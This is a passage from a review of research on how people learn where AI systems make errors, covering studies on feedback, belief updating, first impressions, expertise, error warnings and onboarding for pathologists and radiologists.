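After 20 practice videos, each player judged 40 videos alone. They then judged 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI assistant, and saw the correct answer after each one. Finally, they judged another 40 with the assistant but without the answers. The assistant was right 75 percent of the time for every player, but its errors differed across three versions. One mostly missed stalls, one mostly raised false alarms, and one did both equally often.

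In the lopsided versions, 9 of the 10 errors in each set of 40 videos were of the same type. A player could have described this error boundary in a few words, such as "it misses stalls". Yet after 80 videos with the assistant, 72 percent of the players who answered were unsure what types of errors it made or said they did not know. When Inkpen and colleagues asked which vessels it made more errors on, most players in every group said the errors were equal.

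| Version | Missed stalls per 40 videos | False alarms per 40 videos | Players who said more errors on stalled vessels | Players who said equal | Players who said more errors on flowing vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Mostly missed stalls | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Mostly false alarms | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Of the 33 players who answered after using a lopsided version, only 9 identified the more common type of error. Twelve players who used the balanced version correctly answered "equal," but this is weak evidence that they had learned anything, because "equal" is also a natural guess for someone who has no idea.

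The difference from Marvin's game is striking, because "it misses stalls" is a simpler rule than "it is wrong about small circles". But a worker could see that an object was small and round before deciding whether to accept the verdict, whereas a player could not see in advance that a vessel had stalled, since that was the question. To use the rule, the player would have to infer that a "stalled" verdict was almost always right and that a "flowing" verdict might be a missed stall. In 40 videos, the version that mostly missed stalls gave 28 "flowing" verdicts, of which 9 were wrong, and 12 "stalled" verdicts, of which 1 was wrong. A stall also did not always lead to an error, because the same assistant caught 11 of the 20 stalls, so its errors seemed random from the player's point of view.

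Players also had less reason to look for a pattern in the assistant's errors. They could often judge the video themselves, and 19 of them said they used the assistant when they were unsure. Using it this way doesn't require players to understand its errors, but it helps only if the assistant is good at the cases they find hard.

### Skill as a substitute for a mental model

Even without knowing what errors the assistant made, some players were good at rejecting them. Inkpen and colleagues divided the players into three groups by how well they had played without the assistant. The nine best players rejected about 80 percent of the assistant's wrong recommendations, the middle group about 60 percent, and the weakest group about 36 percent. The best players could see for themselves that a vessel was flowing.

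The type of error mattered too. Players rejected 68 percent of the wrong recommendations from the version that mostly raised false alarms, and 48 percent from the version that mostly missed stalls. They did better with the first version because they were better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones, which made false alarms easier to catch, and not because they had learned more about that version.

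This way of catching errors has limits. The nine best players were right 88 percent of the time both alone and with the assistant, although nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The weakest players improved from 51 to 67 percent, but they would have done better by accepting all of the assistant's answers, which were right 75 percent of the time. In the middle group, 20 of the 33 players improved and 11 got worse. A better picture of the assistant's errors could have helped this group most, because they had to choose between their own judgment and one that was about as accurate.

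Inkpen and colleagues suggest choosing a system whose errors people can catch. Mid-level players who used the version with mostly false alarms improved from 70 to 80 percent, a larger gain than with the other two versions. For a hospital, choosing a system this way may be easier than teaching every radiologist where a program fails. But the hospital would need to know which errors its radiologists catch, and those may differ between a trainee and a specialist.

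### What happens without the right answer

Players rated the assistant's performance at 2.45 on a five-point scale after the videos in which Inkpen and colleagues showed the correct answers, and at 3.32 after the later videos without them. The assistant's accuracy had not changed. Players probably rated it higher because they noticed fewer of its errors without feedback.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback directly. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model released in 2025 and since withdrawn. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer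 every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. When the adviser that was always wrong disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56 percent of the time at first and 35 percent by the fourth conversation. A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the correct answers, and students followed good and bad advisers about equally. Across all four experiments in the paper, people with feedback followed the helpful adviser 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent.

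The students without feedback had little chance of spotting a bad argument, because they had initially answered only about half of the questions correctly. A domain expert would catch more errors, but people often turn to a system for help with the cases they find hard, where they are least able to recognize a mistake.

Feedback did not always stop students from following a bad adviser. In the last conversation of the first experiment, 61 percent of the students accepted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. They knew its record was poor. Asked afterwards how often it had said something incorrect, they gave an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 among students whose adviser had been right. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a student can choose the other answer.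 But the students were very unsure about the last question, and the adviser argued well.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, mixed up with other causes, or missing. When feedback is late and several systems contributed to a decision, the person also has to work out which one was at fault. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes biases in how people assign blame in this situation. It measures those biases against the choices of an AI agent trained without human involvement, which is a debatable standard for how a person should behave.

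### How fast beliefs change

Researchers can also compare what people learn from feedback with what the evidence supports. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US crowd workers use a simulated AI system for three tasks. The system was 30 percent accurate at finding grammar errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. The workers did ten rounds of each task. After each round they saw the correct answer, then estimated the chance that the system would be right next time.

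The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Here the formula treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases. If the starting belief is p and it carries the weight of S cases, then after r right answers and w wrong ones the new belief should be

(S × p + r) / (S + r + w).

To estimate each person's S, the researchers asked them in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone who expects a single answer to change their mind a lot has a small S.

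Suppose a worker starts the grammar task believing that the system is right 70 percent of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten cases. The system then gets three answers right and seven wrong. By the formula, the worker should now estimate its accuracy at (7 + 3)/20, or 50 percent. Even a worker who reasoned perfectly would therefore be well above the true figure of 30 percent after ten rounds, because the starting belief still counts for half of the estimate.

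The actual workers' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the formula. In the example, they would end at roughly 60 percent, twice the true figure. Workers then relied on the system largely according to these beliefs.

An average like this can be misleading. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 rounds in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the worker's estimate did not change in 67 percent of them. When it did change, it moved by about as much as the formula required. Workers were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected. Similarly, the worker in Marvin's game kept using a partly correct rule until an expensive surprise.

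However, the reanalysis doesn't establish that people learn in jumps, because a worker whose belief has slipped from 70 to 68 percent may not bother to move the slider. Looking only at the rounds with a change also leaves out the rounds in which people should have changed their minds but didn't. Workers who didn't move the slider in any of the 30 rounds saw results just as surprising as everyone else's, and their estimates ended up further from the truth.

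### Mistaking one task for another

These workers estimated how often the system was right, which is less informative than knowing where it fails. The three tasks still form a simple error boundary, because the system was poor at grammar and good at pictures. Workers could see which task they were doing, so they had all the information they needed to judge the system separately on each one.

Workers only partly reset their beliefs between tasks. When a worker finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, they began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, on the grounds that a rational person would start afresh with an unrelated task. That seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about how a system performs on a new task can reasonably take its performance elsewhere as a hint, especially if they believe that well-made systems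 tend to be good at many things. Carrying over a belief becomes harmful when the belief persists despite contrary evidence from the new task.

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 crowd workers to predict how much water two fictional crops would need. Workers received a simple rule for the easy crop, which made their own predictions fairly accurate, but had to find a rule themselves for the hard crop. They could hand either prediction to an AI system. When the system made systematic errors on the hard crop, workers handed over fewer predictions for the easy crop, although the system's predictions for that crop were the best possible. Errors on the easy crop could make workers hand over more predictions for the hard one.

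Erlei and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who sees a program fail on rare diseases might also stop using it for common ones, where it works well. The radiologist would then be greatly overgeneralizing the program's errors. A radiologist may know more than the crowd workers about how to tell the two kinds of case apart, but will see far fewer confirmed errors than the workers saw in an hour.

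## First impressions and assumptions carried over from human work

People revise their beliefs about a system slowly, so what they believe at the start can affect their decisions for a long time. Some early beliefs come from the first few cases, on which the system may perform unusually well or badly. Others come from experience with people. A radiologist who has trained junior doctors knows that someone who misses an obvious fracture will probably miss a subtle one too, and may assume the same of a program.

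### Strengths first or weaknesses first

In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of cases matters. They gave 110 university students a system that searched 30 cooking videos for particular actions, objects and places, then sorted the videos into those that matched and those that did not. Students could also watch the videos. They had to decide whether the kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as a limit on how many days a week the staff could use pineapples.

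The system was a real neural network, and it was much better at recognizing carrots than pineapples. Four of the rules depended on things it recognized well and four on things it often got wrong. The ninth checked that students were paying attention. About half the students started with the system's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. In each group, about half also saw explanations, which showed the parts of a video behind the system's answer, what it had detected there, and how confident it was.

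Students who saw the system's weaknesses first misjudged fewer rules. The effect was modest, with the order explaining about 6 percent of the variation in students' error rates. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the experiment, put the system's accuracy above 92 percent on each of its strengths. But students who started with the weaknesses underestimated these figures more than the others did. The order made no clear difference to students' estimates of its accuracy on the weak items.

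The students who better understood the system's strengths made worse decisions. This is plausible because knowing that a system recognizes carrots well doesn't help anyone reject its mistakes about pineapples. Distrust also did little harm in this task, since anyone can watch a video and recognize a pineapple. It would have harmed the weakest *Stall Catchers* players much more, because their assistant was better than they were.

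Explanations did not reduce students' errors or remove the effect of order. At the end, each student made 12 predictions about whether the system would match a picture to a search. Students were right 60 percent of the time whether or not they had seen explanations, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident. Nourani and colleagues also found that the most doubtful students, those who met the weaknesses first, reported using the explanations less, though the explanations might have changed their minds.

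Some weaknesses were hard to find in any order. Students would soon notice a video wrongly listed as containing pineapple, because the list of matches was usually short. But when the system missed a pineapple, the video went into the longer list of non-matches, where few students would look for it.

### Who notices the errors

Many automated systems work on material that only an expert can judge. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared 55 students and practitioners who had studied entomology at university for at least a year with 56 novices, most of them computing students. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that supposedly came from an AI system. An entomologist on the team had actually written the names and made 21 of them wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct names first, and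 the other half saw all the wrong ones first. All of them rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

Whether people saw the system's correct or wrong names first changed the trust of those with training in entomology but not that of novices. Of the 28 trained people who saw the correct names first, 21 said their trust started high and fell later. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only 8 said their trust rose, although the last 19 names were all correct. Eleven said they never trusted the system. One participant noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous."

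By Bayes' rule, 19 right answers and 21 wrong ones should lead to the same belief in either order, provided the system stays the same. If it may have changed, the recent answers should get more weight. The trained participants who saw the errors first seem to have given more weight to the early answers. Their low trust was still reasonable for a system that was wrong more than half the time. Low trust would do more harm if experts stopped using a bad first version and the developer then fixed it.

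The novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders, probably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong, so a run of correct names would have looked much like a run of wrong ones. Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that novices who could judge the errors might react as the trained participants did. The kitchen experiment supports this, since its participants were not professionals either and the order did affect them. First impressions seem to matter for anyone who can recognize the errors, which in specialized work usually means experts.

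### Human reasons for a machine's mistakes

People who notice an error can still misunderstand why it happened. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes pilot tests with the strategy game *StarCraft 2*. Players defended a base with two squads of marines and could hand one squad to an AI helper. They were moderately skilled, with between 50 and 100 hours of experience.

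The researchers built the helper to fail in about a third of the attacks, when it would stop shooting and walk toward the enemy. For example, it could fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. This error boundary is easy to state, but few players would think of it, since an odd number of marines would not stop a human from fighting.

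The researchers warned players about what the helper could and could not do, but several wrong mental models persisted. Some players saw a few failures, declared that the "AI is terrible," and were reluctant to use it. Others understood the correct explanation of a failure but rejected it because a human would never fail that way. Many described the helper as a person who got overwhelmed or was scared of big enemies. Players credited it with goals and tactics even when it did something as simple as attacking the nearest enemy.

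Experience with other software probably contributed. Druce and colleagues point out that commercial game developers take great care to make computer-controlled characters perform as players expect. Someone used to those characters has little reason to expect that a helper will fight well in one attack and walk into enemy fire in the next.

The researchers had also been misled by an AI system that seemed to act like a person. They had trained it to play *Amidar*, an old Atari game, and it appeared to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment. Their software for explaining its moves produced nonsense, and they spent a long time debugging that software before they suspected the AI system. When they removed the enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the system's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy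 for avoiding enemies.

To correct the *StarCraft* players' mental models, the researchers guided them through an after-action review of recorded games. An experimenter introduced each part of the display. Players then read explanations aloud and said how they interpreted them, several times, before exploring on their own. They also saw sharply contrasting examples of the helper doing well and badly. In the main study, players understood the helper better and scored higher after the explanations. The researchers found no significant improvement when players used the helper without explanations. Some players used the odd rule to their advantage by moving their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

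These results show that people can learn and use an error boundary that makes no sense in human terms, at least when someone shows it to them. They don't show which step mattered most, because players went through all the steps together. Reading aloud may have helped, or the contrasting examples may have accounted for most of the learning.

### From one answer to the next

The *StarCraft* helper did one job, but a language model can attempt almost anything, and nobody can try it on every question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use the answers they have seen to predict how a model will do on other questions. They call this the human generalization function. The function, b(x | x′), is a person's estimate of the chance that a model will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to another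 question, x′.

Two imaginary models illustrate the risk of assuming that a model which can do advanced work can also do easier work. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user might correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the same number of questions on each subject they trust a model with, the first model is always right and the second is wrong a third of the time. The second still gives twice as many correct answers, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

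Vafa and colleagues measured the function by collecting 18,972 survey responses on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change it.

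People's inferences were regular enough to predict. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person's estimate would change. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). In one example, a correct answer to an easy question about color did little to change people's confidence in the model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it. This reasoning makes sense for a student, but Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed a basic arithmetic problem.

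### When a more capable model scored worse

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If a model answered correctly, the score was the person's confidence, b. If it answered wrongly, the score was α(1 − b), which rewards doubt and gives mistakes more weight when α is large. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses α, then by the break-even rule from the game with Marvin, a user should rely on the model only when their confidence is above α/(1 + α).

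The table shows four of the eight models, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50 and 90 percent thresholds and worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

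The scores show only that people were badly overconfident in every model on the questions it failed, and just slightly more so in GPT-4. At the 99 percent threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong, and roughly equals people's average doubt that it would get them right. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61 percent. The scaling also removes GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it failed fewer questions.

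That small difference is also uncertain, because it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and the confidence figures are BERT's estimates. The survey did not name the models, so nobody formed an impression of GPT-4 by using it. All eight models are now old, and the researchers note that people's expectations may change as they get to know language models better.

### Easy for people, hard for the machine

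Later experiments examined the assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI*. Participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems whose difficulty for people did not indicate whether ChatGPT would solve them. They still relied heavily on human difficulty, and the mistake could persist after they had seen many results. When the researchers made the AI seem less human, people were less likely to use it where they shouldn't. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux said that people overreact to successes on hard tasks and mistakes on easy ones.

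Conversational interfaces may encourage people to carry over assumptions from human work. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that people expect humanlike interfaces to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence. Habits from working with people can also cause practical problems. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some first-time users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, thought they had to hand over a task one step at a time, as one might with a new assistant. The agents treated the first step as the whole task. Users learned by trial and error what the agents could do, and their knowledge was limited to the tasks they had tried.

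A mistake on an easy task doesn't always discourage people from using a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success.

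People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more. The number of failures had a clearer effect on bids, which fell from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. But a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent prize implies only about a 54 percent chance of success, and these people had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten. Some may have been cautious bidders or doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool.

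Anthis and colleagues suggest separating whether a tool's abilities match what people expect from whether people can see clearly what those abilities are. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it excels at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, but people rely on it without worry because its limits are clear. The failures in the diagram experiment were also easy to see, because they fell at one end of a scale from simple to complex. Errors on easy cases may put people off more when they seem unpredictable.

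### Does expertise help or hurt?

Expertise helps people notice errors. The people trained in entomology could see that many of the names were wrong, and the best *Stall Catchers* players rejected most of their assistant's bad advice. People who can't see errors can't learn where they occur, and the novices in the insect study ended up trusting a bad system far too much.

It is less clear whether expertise helps people draw the right conclusion from an error. Experts have a detailed sense of which cases in their field are easy, which helps them judge a colleague but may help little in judging a program. They can also think of more explanations for a mistake. A cardiologist who sees the readmission program miss a very sick patient may decide that it "doesn't understand" heart failure, when the cause was a missing field in the record. The *StarCraft* players reasoned this way, but the only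 evidence is a set of remarks from pilot tests, and Druce and colleagues did not compare the players with people who had never played the game.

In one of the studies by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), real estate experts estimated listing prices for German apartments with an AI system that explained which features it had used. Such explanations changed how people weighed information and what they believed about the subject, such as what makes an apartment valuable. People more readily accepted explanations that fit their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even build up. These findings concern beliefs about apartments more than beliefs about where the system fails, but they suggest that explanations won't reliably correct an expert who has already settled on the wrong reason for an error.

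An expert is probably in a better position than a novice, because a wrong theory about a visible error is easier to correct than an error nobody has seen. To compare them fairly, researchers could show experts and novices the same errors, identify them as errors, and ask both groups to predict the next ones. That would separate skill at spotting errors from skill at learning from them.

### Warning people that the system errs

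A warning is the simplest remedy for a false first impression. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments, none of them with medical experts. Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing a made-up disease from pictures of dark and light cells. They used a simple rule; in one version, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. A simulated AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, which all had the same mix of cells (40 percent dark in the first experiment, 60 percent dark in the other two). Vicente and Matute kept these ten out of the opening samples so that nobody would start with a bad impression of the system.

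In the first experiment, 175 university students did the task. One group read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third received no figure. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the system. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample on which the system failed.

| What students read | Errors with the system | Errors after it was switched off |
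|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Only one of these differences was statistically reliable, although they look large. It was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the samples with the system. Results did not differ reliably between the two ways of stating the same accuracy. Students who received the warning did just as well as the others on the samples where the system was right.

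Students who received no figure estimated that the system was wrong 22 percent of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true rate of 17 percent than either other group's, yet they followed the system's wrong recommendations most often.

A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also helped. In the second experiment, with 198 people from Prolific, those who read the warning misclassified about 17 percent of the samples on which the system failed, versus about 30 percent for those who did not. The gap remained after the system was switched off, with error rates of about 14 and 28 percent.

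The third experiment, with 243 people from Prolific, added a group that worked without the system throughout. People who had the system and read the warning still made more errors than people who worked without it. The warning told them to be careful, but not that the system failed on samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those samples were also the hardest to judge by eye, so people would have been most tempted to follow a recommendation on them.

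## Learning phases before ordinary use

A learning phase can show people which cases to watch, which a general warning cannot do. It uses past cases, so a wrong decision harms nobody. Hospitals seldom provide one. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer care, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training. In one of these projects, trainee surgeons watched a one-minute video about AI before they started using the system.

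### What pathologists wanted to know

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists what they would need to know about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. They interviewed the pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction, including general facts about the assistant before they began using it.

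They asked how well it performed, overall and on tissue that pathologists find difficult, and what information it used, such as whether it had the patient's history. They wanted to know whose diagnoses it had learned from and whether it tended to grade cancers as more or less severe than they would. They also asked what its developers had designed it to do, since a system tuned to miss as few cancers as possible will raise more false alarms.

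The pathologists compared this to having a sense of a colleague's standards, and how those differ from their own, when they ask for a second opinion. If a colleague tends to grade high, a high grade from that colleague is weaker evidence of severe cancer, and a low grade is stronger evidence of mild cancer. A pathologist who knows an assistant's tendencies can adjust for them in the same way.

The comparison to a colleague has limits, because the assistant also made mistakes that no colleague would make. It might mark half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a colleague may conclude from such a mistake that it is incompetent, even if it is reliable in most other cases.

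Five years later, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about the same problem for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024). They noted that researchers still did not understand well how to introduce AI systems to people without technical backgrounds.

### From a list of wishes to a rule

The developers of the prostate assistant found the pathologists' questions hard to answer. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how they prepared onboarding, a planned introduction to the assistant's abilities and limits, for 20 pathologists in a later study. At first the developers could not say how the assistant performed on crushed tissue, because nobody had recorded which samples were crushed. Each engineer knew of some odd mistakes, but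 nobody had a complete list.

The usual statistics did not help the pathologists much either. They could not use precision (the share of the assistant's positive findings that are correct) or recall (the share of true cases it finds) to make decisions, because they did not know how often they themselves were wrong on the same kinds of case. They found it more useful to ask, "If I think this is grade group 2, how likely am I to be grading too high, and how likely is the assistant?"

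When the team compared the assistant with general pathologists, it was particularly good at distinguishing grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2. The onboarding slides therefore included a rule that a pathologist who was unsure between the two should consider the assistant's answer carefully if it was group 1. The rule identifies a situation in which the assistant is likely to be better than the pathologist, which is what the pathologist needs to know when they disagree, but it doesn't describe the assistant's whole error boundary.

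The pathologists read the slides before they started and received a short summary each week of the eight-week study. Seventeen of them answered questions at the end, and many said the rule was the most valuable part. Nine of the seventeen mentioned it when asked what they remembered.

| | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nine who mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
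| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

The assistant seems to have been more helpful to pathologists who remembered the advice. But Cai and colleagues chose this comparison after the study ended, and pathologists who remember advice may also be more careful in other ways. All the pathologists received the slides, so the study cannot show how much onboarding improved their work. It does show how easily people forget a one-sentence rule, even with weekly reminders. One pathologist said it was hard to absorb the material without seeing how the tools were actually used.

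### Twenty radiologists and three teaching scans

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) describes onboarding built around real scans. The AI system searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, and estimated whether each one was malignant. Twenty physicians from seven Dutch hospitals took part, 17 specialists and three residents. They worked in a quiet room at their hospital, on a screen that resembled their usual software.

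All the radiologists started with a tutorial that used three scans to show what the system did well and where it went wrong. The examples included obvious cancers, nodules the system had missed, and places where it had marked a nodule by mistake. Half the radiologists went through this material step by step. The other half also answered four questions about the system and received feedback on their answers.

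Each radiologist then assessed seven new scans. They first worked alone, recording how many nodules they saw, how likely the patient was to have cancer, and when the patient should come back. Then they saw the system's findings and could change their answers. For half of them, the system also appeared to list each nodule's features, such as its size and edges, but two expert radiologists had written these lists.

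Ewals and colleagues measured the radiologists' mental models with 11 questions about what the system could and could not do, each answered "yes", "no" or "I do not know". The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it, and did not change significantly after the seven scans. Scores rose with both versions of the tutorial, and the difference between the versions was not significant.

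The version of the tutorial also made no significant difference to how often radiologists changed their answers after seeing the system's findings. In 140 assessments, they changed their nodule count 27 times, their estimate of the chance of cancer 32 times and their follow-up advice 12 times. Their follow-up advice was correct in 94 assessments before they saw the findings and in 100 afterwards.

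### What the radiologists learned

Ewals and colleagues conclude that onboarding is very important, partly because the radiologists' mental models did not improve with use. The tutorial very probably caused the rise in scores, although the study had no comparison group without a tutorial. But the rise may show only that the radiologists remembered what they had read a few minutes earlier. The questions were about the system's abilities and limits, which the tutorial had just explained, and the radiologists had already seen the questions once.

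An answer of "I do not know" earned no points, the same as a wrong answer, while someone who guessed "yes" or "no" every time would average 5.5 out of 11. Scores would therefore rise somewhat even if the tutorial only made radiologists more willing to guess.

The finding that use taught the radiologists nothing more is weaker than it looks. The researchers knew whether each patient had developed cancer in the following five years, but the procedure they describe doesn't include telling the radiologists, so a radiologist who disagreed with the system could not find out which was right. All seven patients had cancer, so the radiologists also could not see how the system behaves with healthy people. They had all done the tutorial first, which left them less to learn. A fairer test of learning from use would have included a group that skipped the tutorial and was told the outcome for each scan.

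Although the questionnaire did not detect it, some radiologists noticed that the system gave different cancer estimates for nodules that looked alike and had the same listed features. Trust fell significantly among the radiologists who saw the feature lists, but not among the others. Ewals and colleagues acknowledge that this drop in trust may have been appropriate, since the system may really have been inconsistent.

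With ten people in each group and scores that varied this much, the comparison between the two tutorials could reliably detect only a difference of about two and a half points or more, which is nearly as much as the whole tutorial added. Answering four questions could easily raise scores by a point without the study detecting it.

The study also does not show whether a better score leads to better decisions. The system marked at least one false nodule in four of the seven scans, but the researchers did not analyze how often radiologists accepted these marks. They recommend a larger study to find out.

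Like the pathologists, the radiologists wanted to know more about the data behind the system and found its probabilities hard to interpret. Even when the system reported "high confidence" that a nodule was malignant, the stated chance that it was right was only 38 percent. Radiologists need someone to explain what to do with such a result.

### How many practice cases, and which ones

Three scans can introduce a few types of mistake, but they are too few to show how common each one is or when to expect it. A hospital that picks practice cases at random will need many of them. If a type of error occurs in 5 percent of cases, a doctor has a 40 percent chance of seeing it at least once in ten cases and a 92 percent chance in 50. Even then, one example may not reveal the pattern, as the worker in Marvin's game found with small red circles.

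It is more efficient to choose practice cases deliberately, by hand or with an algorithm, so that they include more failures than doctors would see in ordinary work. Doctors then need to know how common these failures are, or they will think the system is worse than it is. They also need similar cases that the system gets right. If every practice case with a nodule near a blood vessel is a failure, doctors may learn to reject everything the system marks near blood vessels.

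Leaving out failures altogether is riskier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
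|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw the same flawless start, so the experiment doesn't show how much that start contributed to the results. They might have followed wrong suggestions almost as often without it. Ten correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time will get ten random cases right about a third of the time. A product demonstration with ten carefully chosen cases provides no evidence of reliability.

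### Answering first and finding out who was right

The Dutch radiologists had to give their own answer before they saw the system's. This shows where the two disagree and keeps people from persuading themselves afterwards that they would have given the same answer. The pathologists' rule also depends on answering first, since a pathologist has to know which grade they were leaning toward. Answering first takes time, which may be hard to find in daily work but is easier to justify for a few dozen practice cases. Neither study tested whether people learn more this way than by seeing the system's answer immediately.

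After answering, people need to find out whether they or the system was right, but this feedback can mislead them if it depends on their own decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians recruited through Prolific decided whether to give a new medicine to each of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the medicine and half as having low sensitivity. Immediately after each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient recovered.

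The "high sensitivity" and "low sensitivity" labels were meaningless, since in each group 70 percent of patients recovered with the medicine and 20 percent without it. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 100, the correct rating of the medicine's effectiveness was therefore 70 − 20 = 50 for both groups. The physicians rated it 69.5 on average for "high sensitivity" patients and 51 for "low sensitivity" patients.

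The physicians' own choices may explain much of this. They treated 89 percent of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56 percent of the others. The table uses these averages and the recovery rates to show what a typical physician would have seen.

| AI label | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered | All patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 19 of 27 | 0 or 1 of 3 | 65% |
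| Low sensitivity | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 48% |

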